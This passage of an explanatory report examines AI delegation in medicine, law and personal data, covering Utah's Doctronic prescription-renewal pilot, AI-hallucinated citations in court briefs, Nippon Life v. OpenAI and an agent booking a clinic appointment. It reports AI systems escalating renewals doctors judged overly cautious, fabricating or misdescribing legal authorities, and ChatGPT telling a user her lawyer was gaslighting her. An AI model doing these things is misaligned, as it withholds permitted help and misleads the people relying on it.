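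That last exclusion is looser than it sounds. The memorandum itself describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins, and both are on the list. It also proposed new conditions for several drugs after members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns:

| Drug | Main concern | Proposed condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Flecainide**, for irregular heartbeat | Dangerous heart rhythms | Remove it from the list |
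| **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which prevent clots | Bleeding | Ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures before each renewal. Start with 30 days, require current laboratory results, and have a doctor see the patient at about day 90 |
| **Prednisone**, a steroid | Effects on blood sugar, bones and the adrenal glands | Never renew a short tapering course automatically. For long-term use, require a doctor's visit at day 60 and every quarter after that |
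| **Chlorthalidone**, a diuretic | Disturbed salt levels | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a doctor's visit at day 90 |

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, later reported that the state had removed one drug and clarified the process for some others.

The state also considered requiring access to each patient's full medical record. Instead, it requires Doctronic to recommend that patients share the record or have a free telehealth appointment, and to document why any patient declines. Requiring the full record would have excluded many of the people the pilot was meant to help, since an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. But people without a regular doctor are also less likely to have had a recent blood test, so making the record optional increases the risk for the patients Doctronic has the least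 information about.

### Three stages of physician review

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| **Two** | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| **Three** | Everyone later | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals |

Published accounts differ on these numbers. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes 250 renewals for each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in stage two. The table follows the signed agreement.

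It would be safer to count the patients checked in each drug class separately. If doctors check 250 patients across 192 drugs, they will see few or no patients on many of those drugs.

The stage-three sample is more likely to catch common faults than rare ones. Suppose an update makes the AI wrong in 1% of renewals, and doctors check 100 of the 1,000 it issues that month. The sample then has a 37% chance of containing no errors. If it contains one, the patient may have been taking the drug for weeks before a doctor checks the renewal.

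### Results from the first five months

Utah published its first results in May 2026, all from stage one. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information for the rest. Fierce Healthcare adds that a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, and that at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Doctors considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

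For every 1,000 requests, those percentages work out as follows:

| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approved | 22 |
| Escalate | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Doctor found it overly cautious | 87 |

Neither outlet gives the number of requests, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in stage one seven months after launch, so unless the state extended that stage, the results come from at most 250 patients. If there were 250 requests, the 91% figure would have a 95% interval of about 86% to 94%.

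The figures show that the AI was selective about which prescriptions it renewed. A program that renewed every prescription would have matched the doctors about 74% of the time, if the overly cautious escalations are counted as renewals the doctors would have accepted. Doctronic's AI matched them in 91% of the cases it renewed.

The 97% is less informative because a second doctor could only raise the approval rate. Nobody reports asking a second doctor to look for problems in the renewals that the first had approved. The second doctors shared the first doctors' doubts in about a third of the disputed cases. If each doctor had wanted more information at random 9% of the time, the second doctors would have shared those doubts in only about 9% of the disputed cases. Some of these cases therefore probably did lack something important, unless the second doctors were influenced by knowing that a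 colleague had objected.

According to the state's slides, doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. To establish that, two doctors would each have to review every case independently, including the ones that looked fine.

All the published reviews came from Doctronic's own doctors. In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Stanford Law School, 2026) criticised the lack of a plan for independent evaluation. Utah has since started one.

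### What 250 patients can show

About three months after launch, no serious safety incidents had been reported, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Even if none of the first 250 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 1.2% under the 3/n bound, or 120 in 10,000 patients.

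Even the 1.2% bound applies to the AI and a doctor working together, since a doctor had to approve every renewal. To measure the risk from the AI alone, the state would have to count the renewals that would have caused harm if a doctor had not stopped them. If reviewers notice 80% of these and find none among 250 patients, the upper bound is 1.5%. Stage two will be more informative because the AI will act first. If none of the 1,000 patients in that stage comes to serious harm, the bound falls to 0.3%.

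These bounds apply to the average patient, and most patients will be taking fairly safe drugs. If only ten of the 250 are on a blood thinner and none of them bleeds, the rate of serious bleeding among patients on blood thinners could still be as high as 26%.

Harm can also happen without anyone connecting it to the renewal. Doctronic has to report only the injuries it learns of. A patient who bleeds six weeks later will go to a hospital, where the staff may not know that an AI renewed the drug. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) warns that the original prescriber may never hear of the renewal either. A monthly report without injuries is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than phone calls to every patient after 90 days.

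### Why agreement with doctors doesn't prove safety

The reviewing doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a stomach ulcer, the AI and the doctor would both approve the painkiller, and this would count as agreement. An independent reviewer who read the same interview would miss the ulcer too. A better test would give some patients an ordinary appointment, with their full record and any necessary blood tests, and compare the decisions.

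The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, warned in a letter of 25 June that agreement rates alone don't establish that a tool is safe to use independently. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. A doctor who sees "renew" on the screen before reading the case may approve a renewal they would otherwise have questioned. The usual remedy is to hide the recommendation until the doctor has decided.

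An agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally. An AI would score 98% whether it wrongly renewed one antihistamine in 50 or one blood thinner in 50. Doctronic did report risk ratings for the disagreements to the state, and none was above "minor-to-moderate". This is reassuring about the errors the doctors noticed, but the ratings can't cover errors the doctors missed.

The evidence from before the launch has similar limits. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plans were compatible with the doctors' 99.2% of the time. The company's founders co-wrote the study, and deciding how to treat a new sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug.

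Under the expected-loss rule, the amount of review by doctors should depend on the drug, whereas under Utah's stages it depends mostly on how many patients have already used the service. Suppose the AI makes a harmful renewal once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer catches 80% of these, and a review takes two minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour. The review costs $5, which is more than Doctronic's fee, and is worthwhile if a harmful renewal does more than $6,250 of harm on average. A serious bleed would easily exceed that, while another month of unnecessary allergy tablets would not.

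### The medical board's objections

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The letter (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026) is dated 20 April, and the state answered it the next day. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story, dates the letter to March, possibly because the head of the AI office had discussed the pilot at the board's meeting that month.

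The signers objected that they learned of the pilot only after it had started. They also argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because a doctor uses it to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. A patient who keeps renewing without these checks may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

The state refused to suspend the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI must ask about the same matters a doctor would, and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. It also objected that board members had written their letter outside a public meeting. The board addressed this objection on 21 May by voting unanimously to ratify the letter, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The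 board and the AI office have since formed a joint working group.

The state's best argument for safety is that a doctor approves everything, but that is true only in stage one. The American College of Physicians objects mainly to what comes after that. It wants independent evidence from varied groups of patients before any AI renews prescriptions without a doctor's approval, including evidence on what the AI misses and whether it wrongly refuses people.

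The memorandum makes a stronger case for the later stages by comparing the AI with ordinary care. Doctors often work through renewal requests in a queue, with little review of each patient. Utah also lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of many drugs without contacting the prescriber. Holding an AI to a standard that much existing care doesn't meet would be odd. But the memorandum acknowledges that a pharmacist may know the patient, that an emergency doctor can examine them, and that missing information matters most in the long-term conditions Doctronic treats. The comparison is poor for a blood thinner, though it is reasonable for an allergy tablet.

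Refusing a renewal can also harm patients. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Only some of those patients stop because they can't get a renewal, and the state doesn't yet have robust evidence that the pilot helps them. An AI that escalates a request on Friday evening may leave someone without a heart drug until Monday. Utah's emergency refill rule can prevent this by letting a pharmacist supply the drug while the patient waits for a doctor.

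Regular renewals also bring people into the clinic, where a doctor may notice an unrelated problem. Stanford Law School lists this among the benefits patients could lose under the pilot. The memorandum's scheduled visits would preserve some of this benefit, but only for patients taking the higher-risk drugs.

### Doctor or device

In the United States, states license the people who practise medicine, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A system that interviews a patient and authorises a drug resembles both a practitioner and a device. Doctronic's executives consider their system part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to the states. Some experts quoted by ABC News think it falls under the FDA's authority. The executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

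Utah can't settle this because its agreement waives only state rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. This lets the pilot continue, but it isn't an approval, and the agency could still intervene.

The answer may also depend on the stage of the pilot. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) describes how, in January 2026, the FDA relaxed its requirements for software that supports clinicians' decisions. Federal law exempts some of this software from device regulation if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Doctronic could argue that its AI fits this description in stage one, when a doctor checks each recommendation. That argument is much harder to make in stages two and three, even if the software is unchanged, because the AI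 sends renewals to the pharmacy before any doctor has seen them.

The FDA can examine a product before it reaches patients and require another review after a major change, while a licensing board examines a person once and then relies mostly on complaints and discipline. Licensing is a poor fit for an AI system because an update can change how it treats every patient overnight. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who now advises the state's AI office on health care, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor expands or alters a tool after approval with much less scrutiny. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she also notes that most of the drugs in the pilot are low risk.

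Utah is considering a model that would combine the two systems. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would supervise a "digital residency" like a new doctor's, and the licensing division would handle later misconduct. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. A licence would make it clearer who may stop a bad system. But revoking it would affect all the AI's patients on the same day, so the state would also need a plan for getting them their drugs.

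### Nolla Health and new prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| **What the AI issues** | Renewals | New prescriptions |
| **Drugs** | About 190, mostly for long-term conditions | A short list of acne treatments applied to the skin |
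| **Doctor approves each one first** | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| **Doctor reviews each one afterwards** | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| **Later review** | 5–10% each month | A weekly sample |
| **3/n bound if no patient in the first two stages suffers serious harm** | 0.24% | 0.6% |

Nolla's AI has a harder task than Doctronic's. When Doctronic renews a prescription, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient, and the patient has usually taken the drug without serious trouble. Nolla's AI has to decide whether a patient's spots are acne and choose a treatment the patient may never have used.

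Nolla's errors should usually do less harm, however. Patients can see when a cream irritates their skin and stop using it. Nolla is also limited to skin treatments, which rules out isotretinoin, an acne drug taken by mouth that can cause severe birth defects. A wrong diagnosis may delay the right treatment, but for most skin conditions that look like acne, a few weeks' delay does little lasting damage. Reviewing fewer patients is therefore easier to justify here than it would be for heart drugs, although a 0.6% bound would still be far too weak if the company later added riskier treatments.

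In the first pilot, the state found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice, and it proposed removing that clause. It applied that lesson to Nolla's contract from the start. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) does not allow Nolla's terms to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs.

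In a later pilot, Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines and requires the AI to hand over to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists a fourth pilot, by August AI, and the state's slides mention about 40 more proposals.

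### Other medical tasks

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, expects AI to also order tests and analyse the results. The case for delegating such work depends on how soon someone would notice a mistake and whether anyone could still correct it.

| Task | When harm appears | Can someone correct it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Booking a routine check-up** | Within days, when the patient or clinic notices | Yes, by rebooking | Run alone |
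| **Booking for someone with new symptoms** | Within hours if the cause is a stroke or heart attack | Often not | Run alone only if any warning sign goes straight to a person |
| **Ordering a routine blood test** | Days or weeks later, often through a false alarm or an unread result | Usually | Run alone from a list a doctor has approved, with a named person responsible for the result |
| **Ordering a CT scan** | Minutes for a reaction to the contrast dye, years for the effects of radiation | No | Ask a doctor |
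| **Changing a dose** | Hours for insulin, weeks for thyroid tablets | Only if someone notices early | Draft the change for a clinician to approve |
| **Approving an insurance claim** | When the insurer audits its payments | Mostly, since the loss is money | Run alone under a cap |
| **Denying an insurance claim** | Weeks or months later, as the patient goes without treatment | An appeal can restore the payment but not the lost time | Leave to a qualified person |

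Slow harm can be as dangerous as fast harm because its cause can be harder to recognize. Too much insulin can make a patient confused or unconscious the same day, which leaves little time to respond but makes the cause fairly obvious. Too much thyroid hormone may cause weeks of poor sleep and a racing heart, which the patient might attribute to stress. There is plenty of time to correct the dose, but that time only helps if the agent schedules a blood test when it proposes the change and someone reads the result.

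Ordering a test is usually less dangerous than failing to follow up on the result. An agent that orders an unnecessary blood test costs the patient an hour and some money. But if a result showing a failing kidney goes to a mailbox that nobody checks, the patient may be worse off than with no test, because everyone assumes that someone is dealing with it.

An insurer's agent should have more power to approve treatment than to deny it. If it wrongly approves a $2,000 scan, the insurer loses up to $2,000 and can change the rule the next day. If it wrongly denies the scan, the patient may have a tumour that grows for three months. The denial also saves the insurer money, so an agent tuned to reduce costs could make this error more and more often. Since 2025, California has required a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to make denials based on medical necessity. An agent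 can still gather the records and approve the clear cases, which would give that professional more time for the rest.

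## Legal advice and court filings

The law reserves much legal work for licensed people but generally lets people represent themselves in court. Someone who can't afford a lawyer can have an AI system write a filing and submit it under their own name. Lawyers also use these systems and sign the results. In both cases, the person who signs is responsible for the text, and the court may act on an error before anyone notices it.

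### A lawsuit, task by task

Suppose a cyclist sues a delivery company over a crash, and her lawyer uses an agent throughout the case.

| Task | What the agent might get wrong | Way back | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research** | Misses a recent decision | Search again before the court rules | Agent |
| **Drafting** | Puts the crash on the wrong street | Edit the draft | Agent |
| **Checking citations** | Passes a case that says something else | Fix the draft, or promptly correct the filing | Agent first, then a lawyer who reads each case |
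| **Advising** | Calls a good claim worthless | Correct the advice before she acts on it | Lawyer |
| **Filing** | Submits the wrong version | Amend or withdraw it, sometimes only with the court's permission | Lawyer |
| **Meeting deadlines** | Records the last day to sue one day late | Usually none once the period has ended | Agent, with a lawyer checking the date |
| **Settling** | Accepts too little | Almost none after both sides sign | Cyclist, on the lawyer's advice |

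A limitation period is the time the law allows for starting a claim. If it ends on Monday and an AI agent files on Tuesday, the defendant can usually get the claim thrown out, however strong it is. Courts make exceptions, such as when the defendant hid the facts, but rarely for a lawyer's own mistake. In *Holland v. Florida* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court gave miscalculating a deadline as an example of an error that doesn't justify extra time. The client could then sue her lawyer for negligence, but she would have to prove that she would have won the original case.

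Checking a deadline for five minutes at $300 an hour costs $25. If the claim is worth $200,000 and the check catches 80% of errors, it is worthwhile when the agent gets more than one deadline in 6,400 wrong. Under the 3/n rule, showing that the agent's error rate is below that would take about 19,000 deadlines without an error.

Dropping a case can also be final. After a dismissal "without prejudice", the plaintiff may sue again, while a dismissal "with prejudice" ends the claim unless a court later overturns it. In US federal courts, a plaintiff's notice of dismissal is normally without prejudice, but it counts as a decision against her if she has already dropped the same claim in any state or federal court. An agent that sees only the current case file can't tell which effect its notice will have. Even a dismissal without prejudice ends the claim if the limitation period runs out before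 the plaintiff sues again.

Attorney-client privilege prevents the opposing side from obtaining confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, but disclosing them to an outsider can waive the privilege. If an AI agent accidentally emails the lawyer's case notes to the opposing company, federal rules let the lawyer demand them back. The privilege survives if the lawyer took reasonable precautions and acted promptly, though the company's lawyers may already have read the notes.

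Clients can also create records that aren't privileged by themselves. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case weren't privileged, even though he later gave them to his lawyers. A proposed Florida Bar opinion would have lawyers warn clients about this risk (Robert, 2026, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*).

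### Two Florida briefs with 46 errors

In August 2026, a Florida appeals court sanctioned Kenneth Keefe, a lawyer who had used AI to prepare an appeal against U.S. Bank. In *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Association* (Rothstein-Youakim, 2026), the court counted 46 AI errors, 31 in his main brief and 15 in his reply. All 31 errors in the main brief involved real cases that Keefe cited or quoted for things they don't contain. He cited a case about whether a houseboat qualified for a homestead exemption as authority on the rights of good-faith buyers. The reply included a case that doesn't exist.

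Software that only confirms a cited case exists would have flagged nothing in the main brief. Searching each case for the quoted words would have caught the false quotations. Somebody has to read a case to find out whether it supports the argument.

U.S. Bank pointed out two of the errors before Keefe filed the reply, which contained more errors. The court then gave him four days to submit a highlighted copy of every case he had cited. He took more than a month to respond, and then wrote that he "did not fully appreciate" that AI tools could produce false citations. The judges fined him $1,000 for misusing AI and $500 for the late response. They also ordered him to pay the bank's legal fees for answering the faulty brief, barred him from passing the costs on to his clients, and referred him to the Florida Bar.

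In one appeal, the court struck a lawyer's two briefs but let his clients replace them with versions whose citations had been verified. It decided the appeal on the replacements, and the clients lost on the merits. In April 2026, however, the Alabama Supreme Court threw out an appeal because of briefs it called "grossly deficient" (Berg, 2026, *Alabama Justices Toss Case Over Atty's AI-Hallucinated Briefs*). A lawyer can't know beforehand whether a court will accept a replacement, so it is safer to treat filing as irreversible.

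Reading the cases an agent cites is usually worth the cost. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases, the agent misdescribes 1% of the cases it cites, and reading each one takes five minutes at $300 an hour. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in the brief is 26%. Reading all 30 cases costs $750, which is worthwhile if a faulty brief would lose more than about $2,900 on average. In one of the cases the Florida court cites, a lawyer had to pay $55,597 for the time the other side spent responding to misstatements of law.

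### Why the signing lawyer is responsible

Under Florida's court rules, a lawyer who signs a document certifies that they have read it and that, to the best of their knowledge, good grounds support it. Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs also represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". This includes people without a lawyer, according to *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse* (LaGrone, 2026). Keefe signed his briefs before the change, but the court held that the older wording already covered them because false authority isn't good grounds.

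New York adopted a similar rule, Part 161, which took effect on 1 June. According to Legal AI Governance's *New York*, a lawyer who signs a document certifies that it contains no fabricated cases or statutes, but doesn't have to disclose the use of AI. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* describes the rule as largely reflecting duties that lawyers already had.

These certifications apply regardless of who or what wrote the text. A partner makes the same promise when signing a model's draft as when signing a junior lawyer's. Judges don't have time to research every argument themselves, so they rely on lawyers to state the law accurately, and they can question or fine the person who signed. If responsibility depended on authorship, a lawyer could avoid it by delegating all the writing.

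Courts consider each signer's conduct when they set the penalty. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a judge fined the lawyer who drafted a brief citing fake cases $3,000 and the lawyers who only signed it $1,000 each. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

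### Sanctions and the number of cases

In 2026, the federal Sixth Circuit imposed much larger penalties on two lawyers over three appeals. Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* lists $26,315.09 in opponents' fees and a $45,000 payment to the court. The six-figure total in the title implies each lawyer owed $45,000. The Florida opinion gives the fine as $15,000, which would fit a charge of $15,000 per appeal. The lawyers had made things worse because, instead of withdrawing the citations, they disputed the court clerk's authority to ask for an explanation.

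Some judges have barred lawyers over their filings. Law360 reports in *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* that a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a lawyer from a case over three filings and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs. In November, the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer whose submission was full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes, according to So (2026) in *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*.

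Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions about false material generated by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it listed 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider the problem major.

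The Fifth Circuit (2026) was more pessimistic in February, writing that the problem showed "no sign of abating". The database then contained 239 US cases involving lawyers. By August it contained 497, so the court had reason to worry, even though the quarterly number of new cases of all kinds was falling.

The database can't provide an error rate for the expected-loss rule because it omits errors that nobody noticed, errors that lawyers fixed before a judge ruled on them, and filings without errors. The decline may also partly reflect a change in the type of error. The Florida opinion quotes a federal appeals court's warning that misdescribed real cases are more likely than invented ones to escape notice. Older tests of legal research tools are no better as a source for *p*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33%, but the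 tools have changed since.

### What bar associations expect of lawyers

On 31 October 2026, the New York State Bar Association approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers*, the guidelines explain how lawyers' existing duties apply to AI but don't amend the state's conduct rules. The binding requirements come from those rules. The guidelines include separate guidance on each of the four subjects below.

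| Subject | Guidelines | What the conduct rules already require |
|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | 3A, 8A | Work diligently, never knowingly misstate the law to a court, and correct earlier false statements |
| **Client authority** | 2A | Let the client decide whether to settle and, in a criminal case, how to plead |
| **Confidentiality** | 6A, 6B | Make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure of client information |
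| **Agents** | 9E | Supervise work the lawyer delegates |

These duties allow the agent to complete little of the work in the cyclist's case, though it can prepare much of it. The lawyer has to verify the citations, and has to get the cyclist's consent before accepting any offer. Before uploading the cyclist's medical records, the lawyer should find out who can read them and how long the provider keeps them. The agent's email account also needs a block on messages to the other side.

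Under the guidelines, lawyers also should not bill clients for time that AI saved or for time spent learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. They may bill for checking the output, according to Captain Compliance's headline. Being able to bill for the check removes one financial reason to skip it, at least for lawyers who charge by the hour.

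Under California's 2026 guidance, lawyers are expected to understand how autonomous an agent is, when it may act without prompting, which data it can access, and what safeguards it needs, according to Daily Journal's *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice*. A lawyer who doesn't know these things about an agent isn't ready to connect it to a court's filing system.

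Under Florida's stricter proposed opinion, agents should never negotiate claims, take depositions (questioning witnesses under oath before trial) or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. The opinion warns that an agent given broad access to manage a lawyer's calendar might also read the lawyer's emails, record meetings and contact attendees. A bar committee was due to vote on the opinion in the second week of December, and a final vote was likely in the spring.

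The ban on negotiating makes sense for the cyclist, because her injuries are hard to value and she can settle only once. The ban is harder to justify for a $200 billing dispute in which the client has already set the lowest acceptable amount and software enforces that minimum. Paying a lawyer to negotiate could cost more than the claim is worth.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

Graciela Dela Torre settled a long-term disability claim with the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024. She signed a release, and the court dismissed her case with prejudice. About a year later, she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her she couldn't. According to Nippon's complaint, she uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT generated a reply saying that he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen it.

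Published counts of her filings differ. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) lists 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and one subpoena in her attempt to reopen the case. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that Nippon alleged more than 60 filings and a subpoena across two lawsuits, which may explain the difference. The filings included a fabricated citation and unsupported accusations against one of Nippon's in-house lawyers.

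Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026, reportedly for $10.3 million. It makes three claims:

- OpenAI practised law without a licence.
- It interfered with the settlement by inducing Dela Torre to break it.
- It helped her abuse the court process.

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to end the case, arguing that Nippon should direct its complaint at people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that improves access to justice. It also argues that a program that predicts text can't have the knowledge or intent that the second and third claims require. Nippon replied that a company is responsible for its product and that OpenAI showed its own intent in how it trained the model. Nippon also alleges that OpenAI knew about the chats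 because it monitors them.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by promoting ChatGPT's legal work while denying that it can give legal advice. The two positions are easier to reconcile than he suggests, since a book of legal forms is also useful without intending anything. But ChatGPT did something a book can't do when it read a person's letters and told them that their lawyer was deceiving them. That exchange is Nippon's best evidence that ChatGPT gave personal advice, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to disrupt a settlement it may never have heard of.

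The case was still pending in October, with no reported ruling on OpenAI's motion. Nippon may also have chosen the licensing law that is harder to win under. A 1917 Illinois law specifically bars corporations from providing legal services, but Nippon relied on an older one written for unlicensed individuals.

Dela Torre may have harmed her own position too. By uploading her lawyer's letters, she risked waiving the privilege that protected them.

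### Should AI systems be allowed to give legal advice?

Every US state restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers. Kalish traces the concern about unlicensed practice to an 1841 Illinois case in which the court rejected a brief signed by an unlicensed agent and described the licensing law as protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

AI strengthens that argument because its mistakes are hard for a non-lawyer to spot. Jonah Perlin, a Georgetown law professor whom Pierga interviewed, points out that people without lawyers have long used books of legal forms, but that AI output can look convincing even when it is wrong. AI-generated filings also burden courts and opponents, since someone has to read each one and an opponent may have to pay a lawyer to answer it. *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026) reports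 that in November 2026, a Florida appeals court ordered a clerk to reject further filings from a disbarred lawyer unless a lawyer in good standing signed them. He had filed more than 70 documents since April 2025, many of them generated with AI.

The argument for letting AI draft court filings is that many people have no lawyer. Pierga reports that people representing themselves filed half of the new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025, often because they couldn't afford a lawyer. Without AI, a tenant facing eviction might file a worse response or none at all, and in many courts a tenant who doesn't respond loses automatically. Perlin thinks AI improves access on balance but wants courts to expand their systems for checking citations.

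Dela Torre's case is a poor example for the access argument, since she had a lawyer and his advice was apparently right. It also shows a problem with the usual compromise, which lets AI provide general legal information but not advice about a particular case. Eran Kahana, a lawyer quoted by Pierga, faults OpenAI for building a system that doesn't refuse to give such advice. A system that refused would not have encouraged her to fire her lawyers, but it also couldn't have read the release and told her that her lawyer was right, the most useful answer she could have received. A licensing ban applies to good advice as well as bad, so rules that hold companies liable for harmful advice may work better, if people can prove what caused the harm.

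Courts have been inconsistent in how they treat people who represent themselves and submit filings with AI errors. In January 2026, the Seventh Circuit declined to sanction one such litigant but reminded people representing themselves that "accuracy and honesty matter". In August, a California appeals court ordered a couple to pay their opponents' legal fees for citing nonexistent authorities and fabricated quotes, according to California Courts' *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026).

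Kalish cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in more than 18% of filings by people representing themselves, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. The share that detection software flags isn't the share that AI wrote, because detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text. The same 18% could correspond to quite different true shares:

| AI filings the detector catches | Human filings it wrongly flags | True share written with AI |
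|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 21% |
| 80% | 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 2% | 33% |

These detection rates are illustrative. Researchers can estimate the rate of false flags by running the detector on filings from before ChatGPT existed, although people's writing may have changed since. The yearly rise is therefore better evidence that AI use is growing than the 18% figure is of how common it is. A flag doesn't show whether AI invented the argument or corrected the grammar, or whether the filing is accurate.

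### A regulated AI law firm

In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised a law firm built around AI. The firm, Garfield.Law, helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims courts. Its software drafts reminder letters and court documents but needs the client's approval before each step. The software doesn't propose case law, because the regulator considered the risk of invented cases too high.

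The English regulator could use its ordinary rules because it licensed a firm rather than a program, whereas Utah had to suspend some of its licensing rules for its medical pilots. Named solicitors answer for everything the system produces, and the regulator can discipline them. Debt claims suit this arrangement because the main documents are usually an invoice and a contract, and the amount at stake is known from the start. The cyclist's claim has neither advantage, so Garfield's approval is weak evidence that an AI firm could safely handle her case.

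## Handling personal data

If an agent deletes a patient's medical record, the hospital can restore it from a backup. But if the agent emails the record to the patient's employer, nobody can make the employer forget the illness, which may count against the patient at the next promotion without the patient ever finding out.

In the expected-loss rule, the recoverable share *u* is therefore close to zero for most disclosures, such as those of a medical history, which nobody can replace. Replaceable secrets are an exception. After a card number leaks, the bank can make it worthless by cancelling it and issuing another.

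The harm also depends on who receives the information. A patient's diagnosis should reach the specialist treating them, but not their landlord. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum based her 2004 privacy theory, contextual integrity, on this point. Under the theory, sharing information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. An agent therefore has to judge whether a particular recipient should get a particular fact for the task at hand, because blocking a list of sensitive words isn't enough to protect privacy.

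### Booking an appointment from an inbox

Suppose a woman's doctor refers her to a fertility clinic, and she asks an agent to book the appointment. The agent can read her email and calendar, use the web and send messages. Some of her data leaves her control at every step.

| Step | Who receives data | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| **Search the inbox for the referral** | The company that runs the model | The referral letter |
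| **Look up the clinic** | A search engine | The clinic's name, but not hers |
| **Save notes for next time** | The platform | Usually nothing |
| **Fill in the booking form** | The clinic, and any company that runs its booking system | Her name, contact details and referral |
| **Add the appointment to her calendar** | Everyone who can see the calendar | "Busy, 9 to 11" |
| **Tell her manager she will be late** | Her manager and her employer's email system | "I'll be in at 11 on Thursday" |

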